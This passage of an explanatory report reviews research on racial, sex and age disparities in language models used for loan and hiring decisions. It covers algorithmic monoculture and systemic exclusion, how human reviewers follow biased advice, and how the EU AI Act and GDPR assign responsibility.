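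*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) adapted the paired audit to language models. The researchers took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. The table shows how much worse or better Black applicants did than otherwise identical white applicants, in percentage points. For the third row, the researchers compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state.

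| How the prompt signalled race | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stated it | −8.5 | +0.35 |
| Name only | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City only | No significant gap | +0.06 |
| Stated it, with an instruction to "use no bias" | No significant gap | +0.14 |

Few lenders would give a model an applicant's race, so the second row is more realistic than the first. The approval gap in that row is about the size of the unexplained gap among human lenders. The disparities were larger for applicants with low credit scores, who already have the most difficulty borrowing. When the prompt stated race, all eight general models that Bowen and colleagues tested suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

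Higher risk doesn't seem to justify these rates. In a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans, Black borrowers fell behind on payments about as often as white borrowers. After adjusting for credit risk, the researchers found a racial gap in GPT-4 Turbo's suggestions only when the prompt included the borrowers' actual race.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five general models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. The next table shows how much higher the rates were for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, in hundredths of a percentage point. The first two columns come from prompts that stated race. The prompts for the last column signaled race only through the university the applicant had attended, either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 percent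 of students are Black.

| | Credit score only | Full financial details | Full details, university instead of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

For comparison, Cook and Kazinnik cite a gap of 13.1 in human lending, or 6.5 after adjusting for the applicants' finances. Three of the five models exceeded the adjusted figure even when the prompt signaled race only through the university. That signal is imperfect because most Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church, so a model's output might reflect religion as well as race.

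The first column would have been a poor guide for a lender choosing a base model. Of the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B treated Black applicants worst when the prompt gave only a credit score, but had the smallest gap when it included full financial details. With the added details, Command R went from strongly favouring Black applicants to charging them more.

In Bowen and colleagues' tests, telling the model to use no bias eliminated the approval gap, but Cook and Kazinnik argue that such instructions may only hide a bias that remains inside the model. They prefer to adjust the model's internal calculations, which reduced the gaps by a third on average. An instruction that works on the base model may also stop working once a lender's fine-tuning has changed the weights.

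Both studies used models that were current in 2024. The newer Gemma model in Tripathy and Buckmann's audit approved applicants with Black and white names almost equally often. None of these researchers fine-tuned a model on a lender's decisions or repayment records.

### A specialised model that did better

The best published case that specialisation reduces harm comes from Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Eightfold's product, Match Score, with nine prompted general models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Software had removed names and contact details from the résumés. A candidate counted as successful after reaching a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer. The table shows the lowest impact ratio for any group, alongside the best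 result from any general model on each measure.

| | Match Score | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy (AUC) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Lowest impact ratio by sex | 0.933 | 0.997 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and sex combined | 0.906 | 0.773 |

Match Score was more accurate than the general models and had smaller racial gaps, although GPT-4o treated men and women more equally. If the result holds, the general models' racial gaps weren't necessary for accurate selection. The result also fits Isley and colleagues' finding that carefully chosen measures of applicants' qualifications produced a stronger and more balanced class than general embeddings did.

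But every author worked for Eightfold, which profits if employers prefer its product to a general model. The model and the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test, examine the training data or check how the company chose the sample. Eightfold describes Match Score as a supervised model trained on hiring data, not as a fine-tuned language model. The comparison therefore supports training a model for a specific task, but it isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning.

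The study's labels record employers' decisions, so they have the problems that such labels bring. If some of those employers saw Match Score's ratings before choosing whom to interview, the study would overstate its accuracy, because the ratings would have influenced the decisions used to test them. The study also set each model's cut-off at its median score, which selected more than half of the candidates in most groups. Employers often shortlist far fewer, and the gaps between groups could be larger when they do. The comparison also leaves out error rates by group, so it doesn't show whether Match Score overlooked successful candidates from each group at the same rate.

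### Why a test of the base model predicts so little

A developer testing a base model doesn't yet know much of what will determine the harm, including what job or loan the model will help decide on, which labels a firm will train it on, who will apply, and where the firm will set the cut-off.

The choice of cut-off score alone can change an audit's result. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's.

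| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.57 |

With this model, a lender that approves nearly everyone would pass the 0.8 test, but an employer that interviews one applicant in ten would fail it badly. The result also depends on who applies, since a model that penalises career breaks disadvantages women only if the women who apply are more likely than the men to have had one.

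The labels can matter even more. In Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, the same embeddings led to a slight preference for women or a strong one for men, depending on the scores used as labels. No one could have predicted from testing the language model alone which result an institution would get. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, too, altering the base model barely changed the final disparities.

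Even for the base models themselves, different tests give different answers. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten leading models. Eight of the tests detected bias. On the other two, nearly all the models gave neutral answers such as "unknown", probably because developers had trained them to handle such questions. The researchers then checked whether the eight informative tests ranked the models in a similar order, using Kendall's *W*:

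*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

Here *m* is the number of tests and *n* is the number of models. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the tests and the average total. *W* is 1 if all the tests agree completely, and would average about 0.12 if eight tests ranked the models at random. The observed *W* was 0.07. With only nine models, this result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

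Guey and colleagues added six weaker models in case the leading ones were too similar to rank. Several individual tests became more consistent, but their results still didn't agree with one another, which suggests that the tests measure different things. The models tended to favour women when they had to choose between equally qualified candidates, but followed male stereotypes when they described people freely. In a parallel test on social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the privileged one in 273 of 278 decisions.

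Many of the tests were also too short. If a test's reliability is *r* on a scale where 1 is perfect, the number of times longer it must be to reach a reliability of 0.8 is

*k* = 0.8(1 − *r*) / (0.2*r*)

The hiring test had 12 questions and a reliability of 0.557. To be reliable enough, it would need about 38 questions, or 3.2 times as many. Another test, with 32 questions and a reliability of 0.113, would need about 1,000. The researchers rebuilt all the tests from published descriptions, which may have affected the results. Still, an employer shouldn't choose a base model just because it came first on one fairness test.

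One model, Claude Sonnet 4, refused to choose between candidates based on their names. That may be the right response, but an employer can't tell from it how the model would score applicants after fine-tuning, because a screener trained to score every résumé has no option to refuse.

Minor changes in instructions can also reverse a result. Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral 7B that it was a white, Black or Latino loan officer and gave it only the applicant's race and credit score. As a "white" officer, it charged Black applicants 0.31 percentage points more than white applicants. As a "Black" officer, it charged them 0.37 points less, and as a "Latino" officer there was almost no difference. If changing one word in a prompt can reverse the gap, there is little reason to expect a base model's test result to hold after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, which is a much larger change.

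A base-model test can still serve as a warning. A model whose responses openly favor one group is a poor starting point, and Arzaghi and colleagues' experiments suggest that reducing a model's biased associations may help a little. But a good result can't establish that the adapted system will be fair.

### What an adequate test involves

None of these audits examined a fine-tuned language model while an employer or lender was using it to decide on real applicants. Elsewhere, CALM and the lending model from Seth and colleagues were fine-tuned and tested only in research, while LinkedIn's LANTERN is in use but has no published comparison between groups. Wilson and Caliskan explain that hiring systems are often proprietary, so independent researchers can't get the access they need. They also point out that New York City's audit law lets firms decide whether human involvement exempts them from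 disclosure.

An adequate test covers the final system, including the fine-tuned weights, the instructions, the software that converts applications into text, and the cut-off the firm plans to use. The firm runs this system on real applications from the people it will score and compares selection rates across groups. It should also compare combined groups, such as Black men and older women, because separate results for race, sex and age can hide disparities that affect them.

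The firm then needs true outcomes to compare error rates, including outcomes for a small random sample of the people the system would have rejected. This is the most expensive part, and small firms may not have enough cases. The number of qualified people needed in each group, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

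where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates. If the system selects 60 percent of qualified people in one group and 45 percent in the other, about 170 from each are enough. If the rates are 60 and 58 percent, the firm needs almost 9,500.

Paired applications need fewer cases because the two applicants are otherwise identical. About 1,000 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of two points if the gap and the rate of changed decisions were like those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in Gao and colleagues' audit. The firm should change proxies as well as names. It should also swap names within the same group and run some applications twice, to distinguish bias from instability. But paired tests can't replace outcome data, because a system can treat both versions of an application the same and still be wrong about both.

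The audit itself needs checking too. A firm could deliberately lower one group's scores by a known amount and check whether its audit detects the gap. If the audit misses a planted gap of five points, finding no gap in the real system is only weak evidence that the system treats the groups equally.

Finally, the firm has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, changes the prompt or cut-off, or moves to a new base model. In Gao and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models went from favouring white names in 2023 to favouring Black names in 2024 and showing no clear gap in 2026. A software supplier could change models in a routine update without the employer noticing. The applicants can also change, for example when a lender starts advertising to people without a credit history, so the firm needs to repeat the test at regular intervals even if the software stays the same.

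## When many firms adapt the same or similar models

An audit of one employer's system can't show whether the people that system rejects would get an interview elsewhere. Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 10 percent of capable applicants. If ten employers use ten different models with this error rate and independent errors, a capable person who applies to all ten will be wrongly rejected once on average, and the chance of being rejected by all ten is one in ten billion. If the employers share a single model, each employer's error rate and the average number of wrongful rejections per person stay the same, but 10 percent of capable applicants are rejected by all ten employers and the rest by none.

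*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. *Systemic exclusion* occurs when all or nearly all the systems a person applies to reject them. A small bias also matters more if it is the same everywhere. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination by human recruiters varied widely between employers, so an applicant could often do better elsewhere. A bias in a shared model would affect the applicant at every employer that used it.

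Some people will be rejected many times by bad luck alone. If ten screeners each independently reject half of their applicants at random, their decisions about one candidate can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. All ten reject the candidate in one of these and exactly nine do so in ten, so at least nine reject in 11 of the 1,024, or about 1.1 percent. A higher rate means that the screeners tend to reject the same people. They may share a prejudice or a mistake, or they may correctly agree about who is unsuitable.

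### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Employers can also lose from monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluation or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's own evaluation, but it gives both firms the same ranking with the same errors.

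For example, three candidates might be worth 200, 100 and 0 to an employer. In a Mallows model, one of the kinds of error that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. If each such pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own evaluation and by 0.46 for the algorithm, the firm ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

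| | Other firm uses its own evaluation | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluation | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each gets 123.6, compared with 124.1 if neither does. The best candidate then goes without a job 12.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent when the firms judge separately.

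This happens because the second firm no longer provides a second opinion. If two equally accurate rankings agree on the best candidate, the second firm has to take its own second choice, which is on average as good as the other ranking's second choice. If they disagree, it can hire its own first choice. The benefit of an independent ranking is therefore

benefit = P(rankings disagree on first choice) × average of (first choice − second choice) when they disagree

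Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the firms' own evaluations are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. The proof requires the average in this formula to be positive and the firm that hires second to do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate.

The theorem shows that such a loss is possible but doesn't show that it is large. In the example, the loss is less than half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

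### Sharing a component instead of a whole system

Firms that fine-tune the same base model share only part of their systems. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned early on that many adaptations of one model might judge people more uniformly. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested this idea, which they call the component-sharing hypothesis. They measured how often systems fail the same person, compared with what chance would produce:

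homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

If two systems each misjudge 20 percent of people and their errors are independent, we would expect 4 percent of people to be misjudged by both. If both systems misjudge the same 8 percent, the ratio of actual to expected shared errors is 2.

Sharing training data usually raised the ratio. In one experiment, the researchers trained small conventional classifiers on the German Credit data, one to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain amount. The classifiers failed the same people more often when trained on the same borrowers' records than when trained on different ones. Their error rates were nearly identical either way, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

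Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects on homogenisation. The researchers adapted RoBERTa, a small language model, to four tasks, such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. Homogenisation was highest when they kept the model frozen and trained only a classifier on its output, and lower when they fine-tuned all the weights. It was about as low with a method that left 99.92 percent of the weights unchanged, so the number of shared weights does not reliably predict homogenisation. With image models, contrary to the hypothesis, homogenisation was highest when the models had no pretraining in common.

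These results suggest that firms using frozen embeddings from one model may reject more of the same people than firms that fine-tune it. But the four language tasks used unrelated texts, so the researchers could compare results only for texts about men and women, not for individuals.

### Ten models judging the same candidates

Different base models can also make similar decisions. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten model families from ten developers, including Google, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. They tested two versions of each family, one with pretraining only (which they call the base model) and one that had also been through the developer's post-training.

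The researchers used data on real vacancies and careers to generate ten hiring decisions in each of 76 occupations. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates and asked the model whom to interview. One candidate appeared in eight versions, which varied the race and sex signalled by the name and the age implied by the graduation year (22 to 35 or 45 to 58). Each model judged each version 20 times, ten with the candidates in each order, for a total of 121,600 calls per model. A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

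| | Pretraining only | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic exclusion, all candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest and highest rates for any group | 2.9% and 8.3% | 12.2% and 21.7% |
| Variation in callbacks explained by fit with the job | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |

If ten screeners chose at random, the exclusion rate would be about 1.1 percent. If all ten models always agreed, it would be about 50 percent, because every comparison has one loser. Post-training therefore moved the models well away from chance but not close to complete agreement.

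Most of the increase probably came from the models agreeing more about candidates' qualifications. To separate this from bias, Bone and colleagues averaged each candidate's results over the eight versions, which removes the effect of the name and age. After post-training, the average correlation between two models on these averaged results rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their patterns of bias rose by only 0.092. The candidate's fit with the job, measured by how closely job titles, degrees and skills matched the vacancy, also explained more of the decisions than before post-training.

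However, similar wording is only a rough measure of merit, and the models may also have agreed about irrelevant details. The low starting rate is less attractive than it looks because some of the pretrained-only models chose almost at random, which spreads rejections widely but does not select for merit.

Every group had the same qualifications, so bias explains the differences between groups. Age mattered most. Post-training lowered callbacks for older candidates by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones, widening the gap from 2.1 to 5.7 points. The shift went against older candidates in eight of the ten model families. Among post-trained models, systemic exclusion averaged 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones. Race and sex had less consistent effects, and the models tended to favour Black and female candidates slightly.

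Post-training made exclusion more unequal by one measure and less unequal by another. The difference between the exclusion rates of the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio of those rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

Versions of one model family, Olmo, are available from successive stages of post-training. Its penalty for older candidates rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example instructions and answers. The penalty then fell to 9.3 points. The supervised fine-tuning stage also produced the largest increase in attention to qualifications. This suggests that supervised fine-tuning was the main source of both changes, but the evidence comes from only one model.

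Despite its name, that stage is part of the developer's general post-training, not an employer's adaptation of the model to its own records. Bone and colleagues prompted all the models and fine-tuned none of them for hiring. The exclusion rates they measured also depend heavily on the design of the test, so the direction of the change is better established than its size. When the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates for the various groups rose from under 1 percent before post-training to between 47 and 55 percent afterwards.

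### Better models, more similar mistakes

Agreement between models can do harm when they are wrong in the same way. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random wrong answers would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

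Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. An employer that switches to a more accurate model may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be ones its competitors also make.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 prompted models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. But the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand, and the models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in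 the same direction.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that missing an interview is not the same as missing a job. They argue that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose, although Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share a model. Separate models can also exclude someone whom none of them ranks last. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C, and B is left without a job.

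Kim and colleagues' market simulation supports part of this argument. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those the model favoured could choose between several offers. But applying to more firms helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

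Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would exclude the same people year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. This argument is more reassuring about skills than about age, because older applicants can't change the year they graduated. They accept that a shared model is more likely to exclude a whole group if every available model is extremely biased against some group. But they note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many interacting ones.

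### Would firms' own records make decisions diverge?

Employers have different records, so fine-tuning could make their models' outputs differ more. The best real-world evidence on firm-specific training comes from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with online games. For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier, not a language model, to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its own database. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics' recommendations on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

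Training on each client's own staff did not make the decisions independent. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 percent failed every assessment. If rejections had been independent and equally likely at the average rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Among those who applied to ten positions, a group of only 522 people, 4 percent failed every assessment. The researchers also did a calculation using the actual rejection rate for each position, and found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. They found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data, where employers had no single vendor in common.

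But the models were far from identical. When pymetrics ran 495 of them on a random sample of 939 applicants, each person passed at least 52. In a simulation of people applying to related jobs, an applicant needed 25 applications to have a 99.9 percent chance of passing at least once, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Bias also varied between positions, which an audit that pooled a vendor's clients would not show. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 across all clients combined, above the usual warning level of 0.8. But 10.6 percent of the positions examined had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8, and these positions received 26 percent of the applications from Black applicants.

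Part of the overlap probably came from reusing each applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Employers who fine-tune the same base model would create a similar overlap if their versions of the model had much the same internal representation of a given résumé.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) used a language model to simulate people's beliefs in a security experiment. The original model produced 19 different combinations of beliefs in 929 simulations, while the fine-tuned versions produced at least 200 and real people produced 340. This shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can make one model's answers more varied, but it doesn't show that two employers' models would disagree about an applicant.

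*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found more resistance to change. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including a few metaphors. Adding one example of a metaphor the model already tended to use, such as time as a river, made it much more common in the model's output. A single example of an implausible metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but five to seven repetitions did. An employer's records may repeat a pattern thousands of times, so they could change a model far more than one implausible metaphor did.

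The employers' models may diverge least on people who are rare in every employer's records. If hardly any employer has hired someone with a certain disability or an unusual career, all their models could keep the same association from the base model, as in Salman and colleagues' linear example. Employers with similar past prejudices would also train similar rules into their models. And if employers all used one commercial model to write their training labels, as LinkedIn did for its job-fit ratings, the labels would pass that model's judgements on to all of their models.

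Bone and colleagues suggest that firms could reduce the risk by creating their own post-training data, but they didn't test this. To test it directly, researchers could fine-tune copies of one base model on several employers' records, score the same applicants with every copy, and repeat this with other base models. This would separate the base model's influence from that of the labels in the employers' records. Researchers would also need to know how the applicants later performed, to distinguish capable people whom every model rejects from people who would do badly anywhere. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

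### The gap in evidence on credit

No one seems to have measured systemic exclusion by language models in lending. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists lending among the fields where monoculture is increasingly common, and notes that few decision-makers have the resources to build their own systems. Most financial firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used OpenAI's models, though not necessarily to judge borrowers. The German Credit experiment is the closest evidence, but only one of its two classifiers judged credit risk.

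The results for hiring may not carry over to credit, because a lender usually has no fixed number of loans to give. When an employer wrongly rejects someone, another applicant normally gets the job. If every lender's model wrongly rates a borrower as too risky, that borrower gets no loan, and another borrower may not get one in their place. Hedden and Raghavan's point about a fixed number of jobs is therefore less reassuring about credit.

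Shared errors can also hurt lenders. If their models all underestimate the same risk, the lenders will make the same kinds of bad loans and lose money at the same time. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite an earlier argument that lenders' methods of assessing credit converged before the last financial crisis, then failed together as economic conditions changed.

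## Human review and legal responsibility

Employers and lenders often have a person make the final decision to guard against a model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Lawmakers also rely on human review, but it works only if reviewers recognise and overrule the model's bad recommendations.

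### How far people follow a biased model

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

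Participants chose once without advice and three times with recommendations that the researchers had simulated but presented as coming from an AI system. The "moderate" recommendations either copied or reversed the preference for White candidates that three embedding models had shown in a résumé test. The "severe" ones were all for candidates from one group. The jobs were either well paid, such as construction manager, or badly paid, such as housekeeper. The table shows how often participants favoured the White candidates, based on 1,526 choices.

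| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants' choices, well-paid jobs | Participants' choices, badly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately for White candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately for the other group | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

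When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. When it was severely biased, they resisted it only a little. Even those who rated the advice as poor followed it to some extent. For well-paid jobs, participants were 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the system recommended only candidates from the other group than when they had no advice.

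The experiment probably overstates how readily people follow a model, because the candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by following the advice. It did not test whether they would pass over a strong candidate for a weak one. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring. But candidates near a cut-off are often almost equally good, and a small bias can then decide who gets an interview.

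Some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting exercise that employers use in unconscious bias training, before assessing candidates. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13 percentage points more often than participants who took the test afterwards. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for such training.

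Professionals did not do clearly better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people. Those seeking jobs had earlier added up numbers, and those seeking loans had received money and decided how much to return. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

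Some of the professionals received advice from a random forest, a conventional model. One version used sex and nationality and strongly favoured men, while a "fair" version had access to neither trait. The professionals were equally likely to follow either version, so their review didn't prevent discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias, because they could override it to suit their own preferences. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians to prefer Italian ones.

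In an early summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that the professionals followed the advice in only 55 percent of cases. The professionals were no more likely to override discriminatory advice than other advice, so an employer can't take a high rate of overrides as proof that review is working. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system.

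### What makes review work

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a field study of 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, found a better result. Recruiters there search a database of CVs for people to contact. Before each search, the recruiter could use or skip a model's list of 100 candidates. The model takes a job advertisement and a CV together as input and predicts how well they match. Jobindex trained it on candidates' responses to earlier contact from recruiters. Models of this type usually start from a small pretrained language model, so this evidence is closer to a fine-tuned screener than the two experiments are.

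The next table shows the rate at which the recruiters or the model selected women, divided by the rate for men. The comparison group is everyone whose CV was available, whatever their occupation.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the model's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.85 |
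| – chosen from the model's list | 0.79 |
| – found in the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the model would have chosen, and a slightly more balanced one than recruiters who skipped the list did. The second result is less convincing than the first because recruiters chose when to use the list, so differences between jobs could explain it. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the study doesn't show who got hired.

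Unlike many reviewers, these recruiters could search the whole database and find people the model had missed. A reviewer who receives only a model's top ten résumés can reject some of them but can't consider anyone ranked lower.

If a screener turns down 900 of 1,000 applicants, a recruiter who spends one minute on each rejected résumé needs 15 hours to review them all. Reviewing a random sample of 90 takes an hour and a half. If the screener wrongly rejected 90 people, the sample would contain nine of them on average, which is enough to reveal a problem, but the employer would still have to find the other 81.

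Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, so an employer could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's score, at least for a sample of applications. None of these studies tested that arrangement. Reviewers also need the original application, the authority to overrule the score, and enough time to do so without it counting against them.

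*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a reviewer relied too much on a system without a standard for the right decision. In hiring, that standard depends partly on which idea of fairness applies, and the employer's idea may differ from the software supplier's. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that a reviewer deferred too much.

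Even an excellent reviewer sees one case at a time, but a disparity between groups appears only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the example of a system trained on 1,000 earlier applicants that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 percent. It identifies the risk that the system rates some applicants below their actual suitability. A reviewer can't tell from one low score whether that has happened, so individual review can't replace testing of the whole system.

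### How EU law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to what a system is for and what each firm does with it. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates, and assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. Detecting financial fraud is an exception. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as résumé screeners and credit scorers normally do.

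Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because someone could use it for hiring. If a firm changes an existing system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, Article 25 gives the firm the duties of a provider, the party responsible for a system's design. A firm is also a provider if it builds a new high-risk system on a base model and puts it into service under its own name, even if it is the only user.

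| | Base model's developer | Firm that adapts the model | Firm that uses the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role under the Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| Main duties | Document the model and inform firms that build on it | Manage risks, examine training data for bias, test accuracy, make human oversight possible | Follow instructions, appoint competent reviewers, monitor the system, inform applicants |

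An employer that fine-tunes a model for its own recruitment has the duties in the last two columns. If it instead buys a finished screener and uses it as intended, it has only a deployer's duties. Before using a credit scorer, a lender must also assess the scorer's effect on people's fundamental rights.

The adapting firm depends on the original provider for information about the system. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over what the new provider needs, unless the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores such a restriction could therefore carry full responsibility while knowing little about how the original system works.

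Fine-tuning could in principle also make a firm the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments processed

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, one third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Suppose an employer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 résumés of 1,000 fragments each, going through them three times. This takes about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 1/33,000 of the threshold. The employer would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, but it would be the provider of a high-risk system, because that depends on the system's purpose and not on computation.

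This division fits the evidence on fine-tuning. A few thousand biased labels can change who gets an interview, however little computation the training needs, and the firm that chose the labels is in the best position to check them. But the high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

### When a score is itself a decision

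Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives European applicants a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the applicant explicitly consents, but even then the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

A firm might try to avoid Article 22 by separating the score from the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

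The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank made the decision but lacked the information to explain the score.

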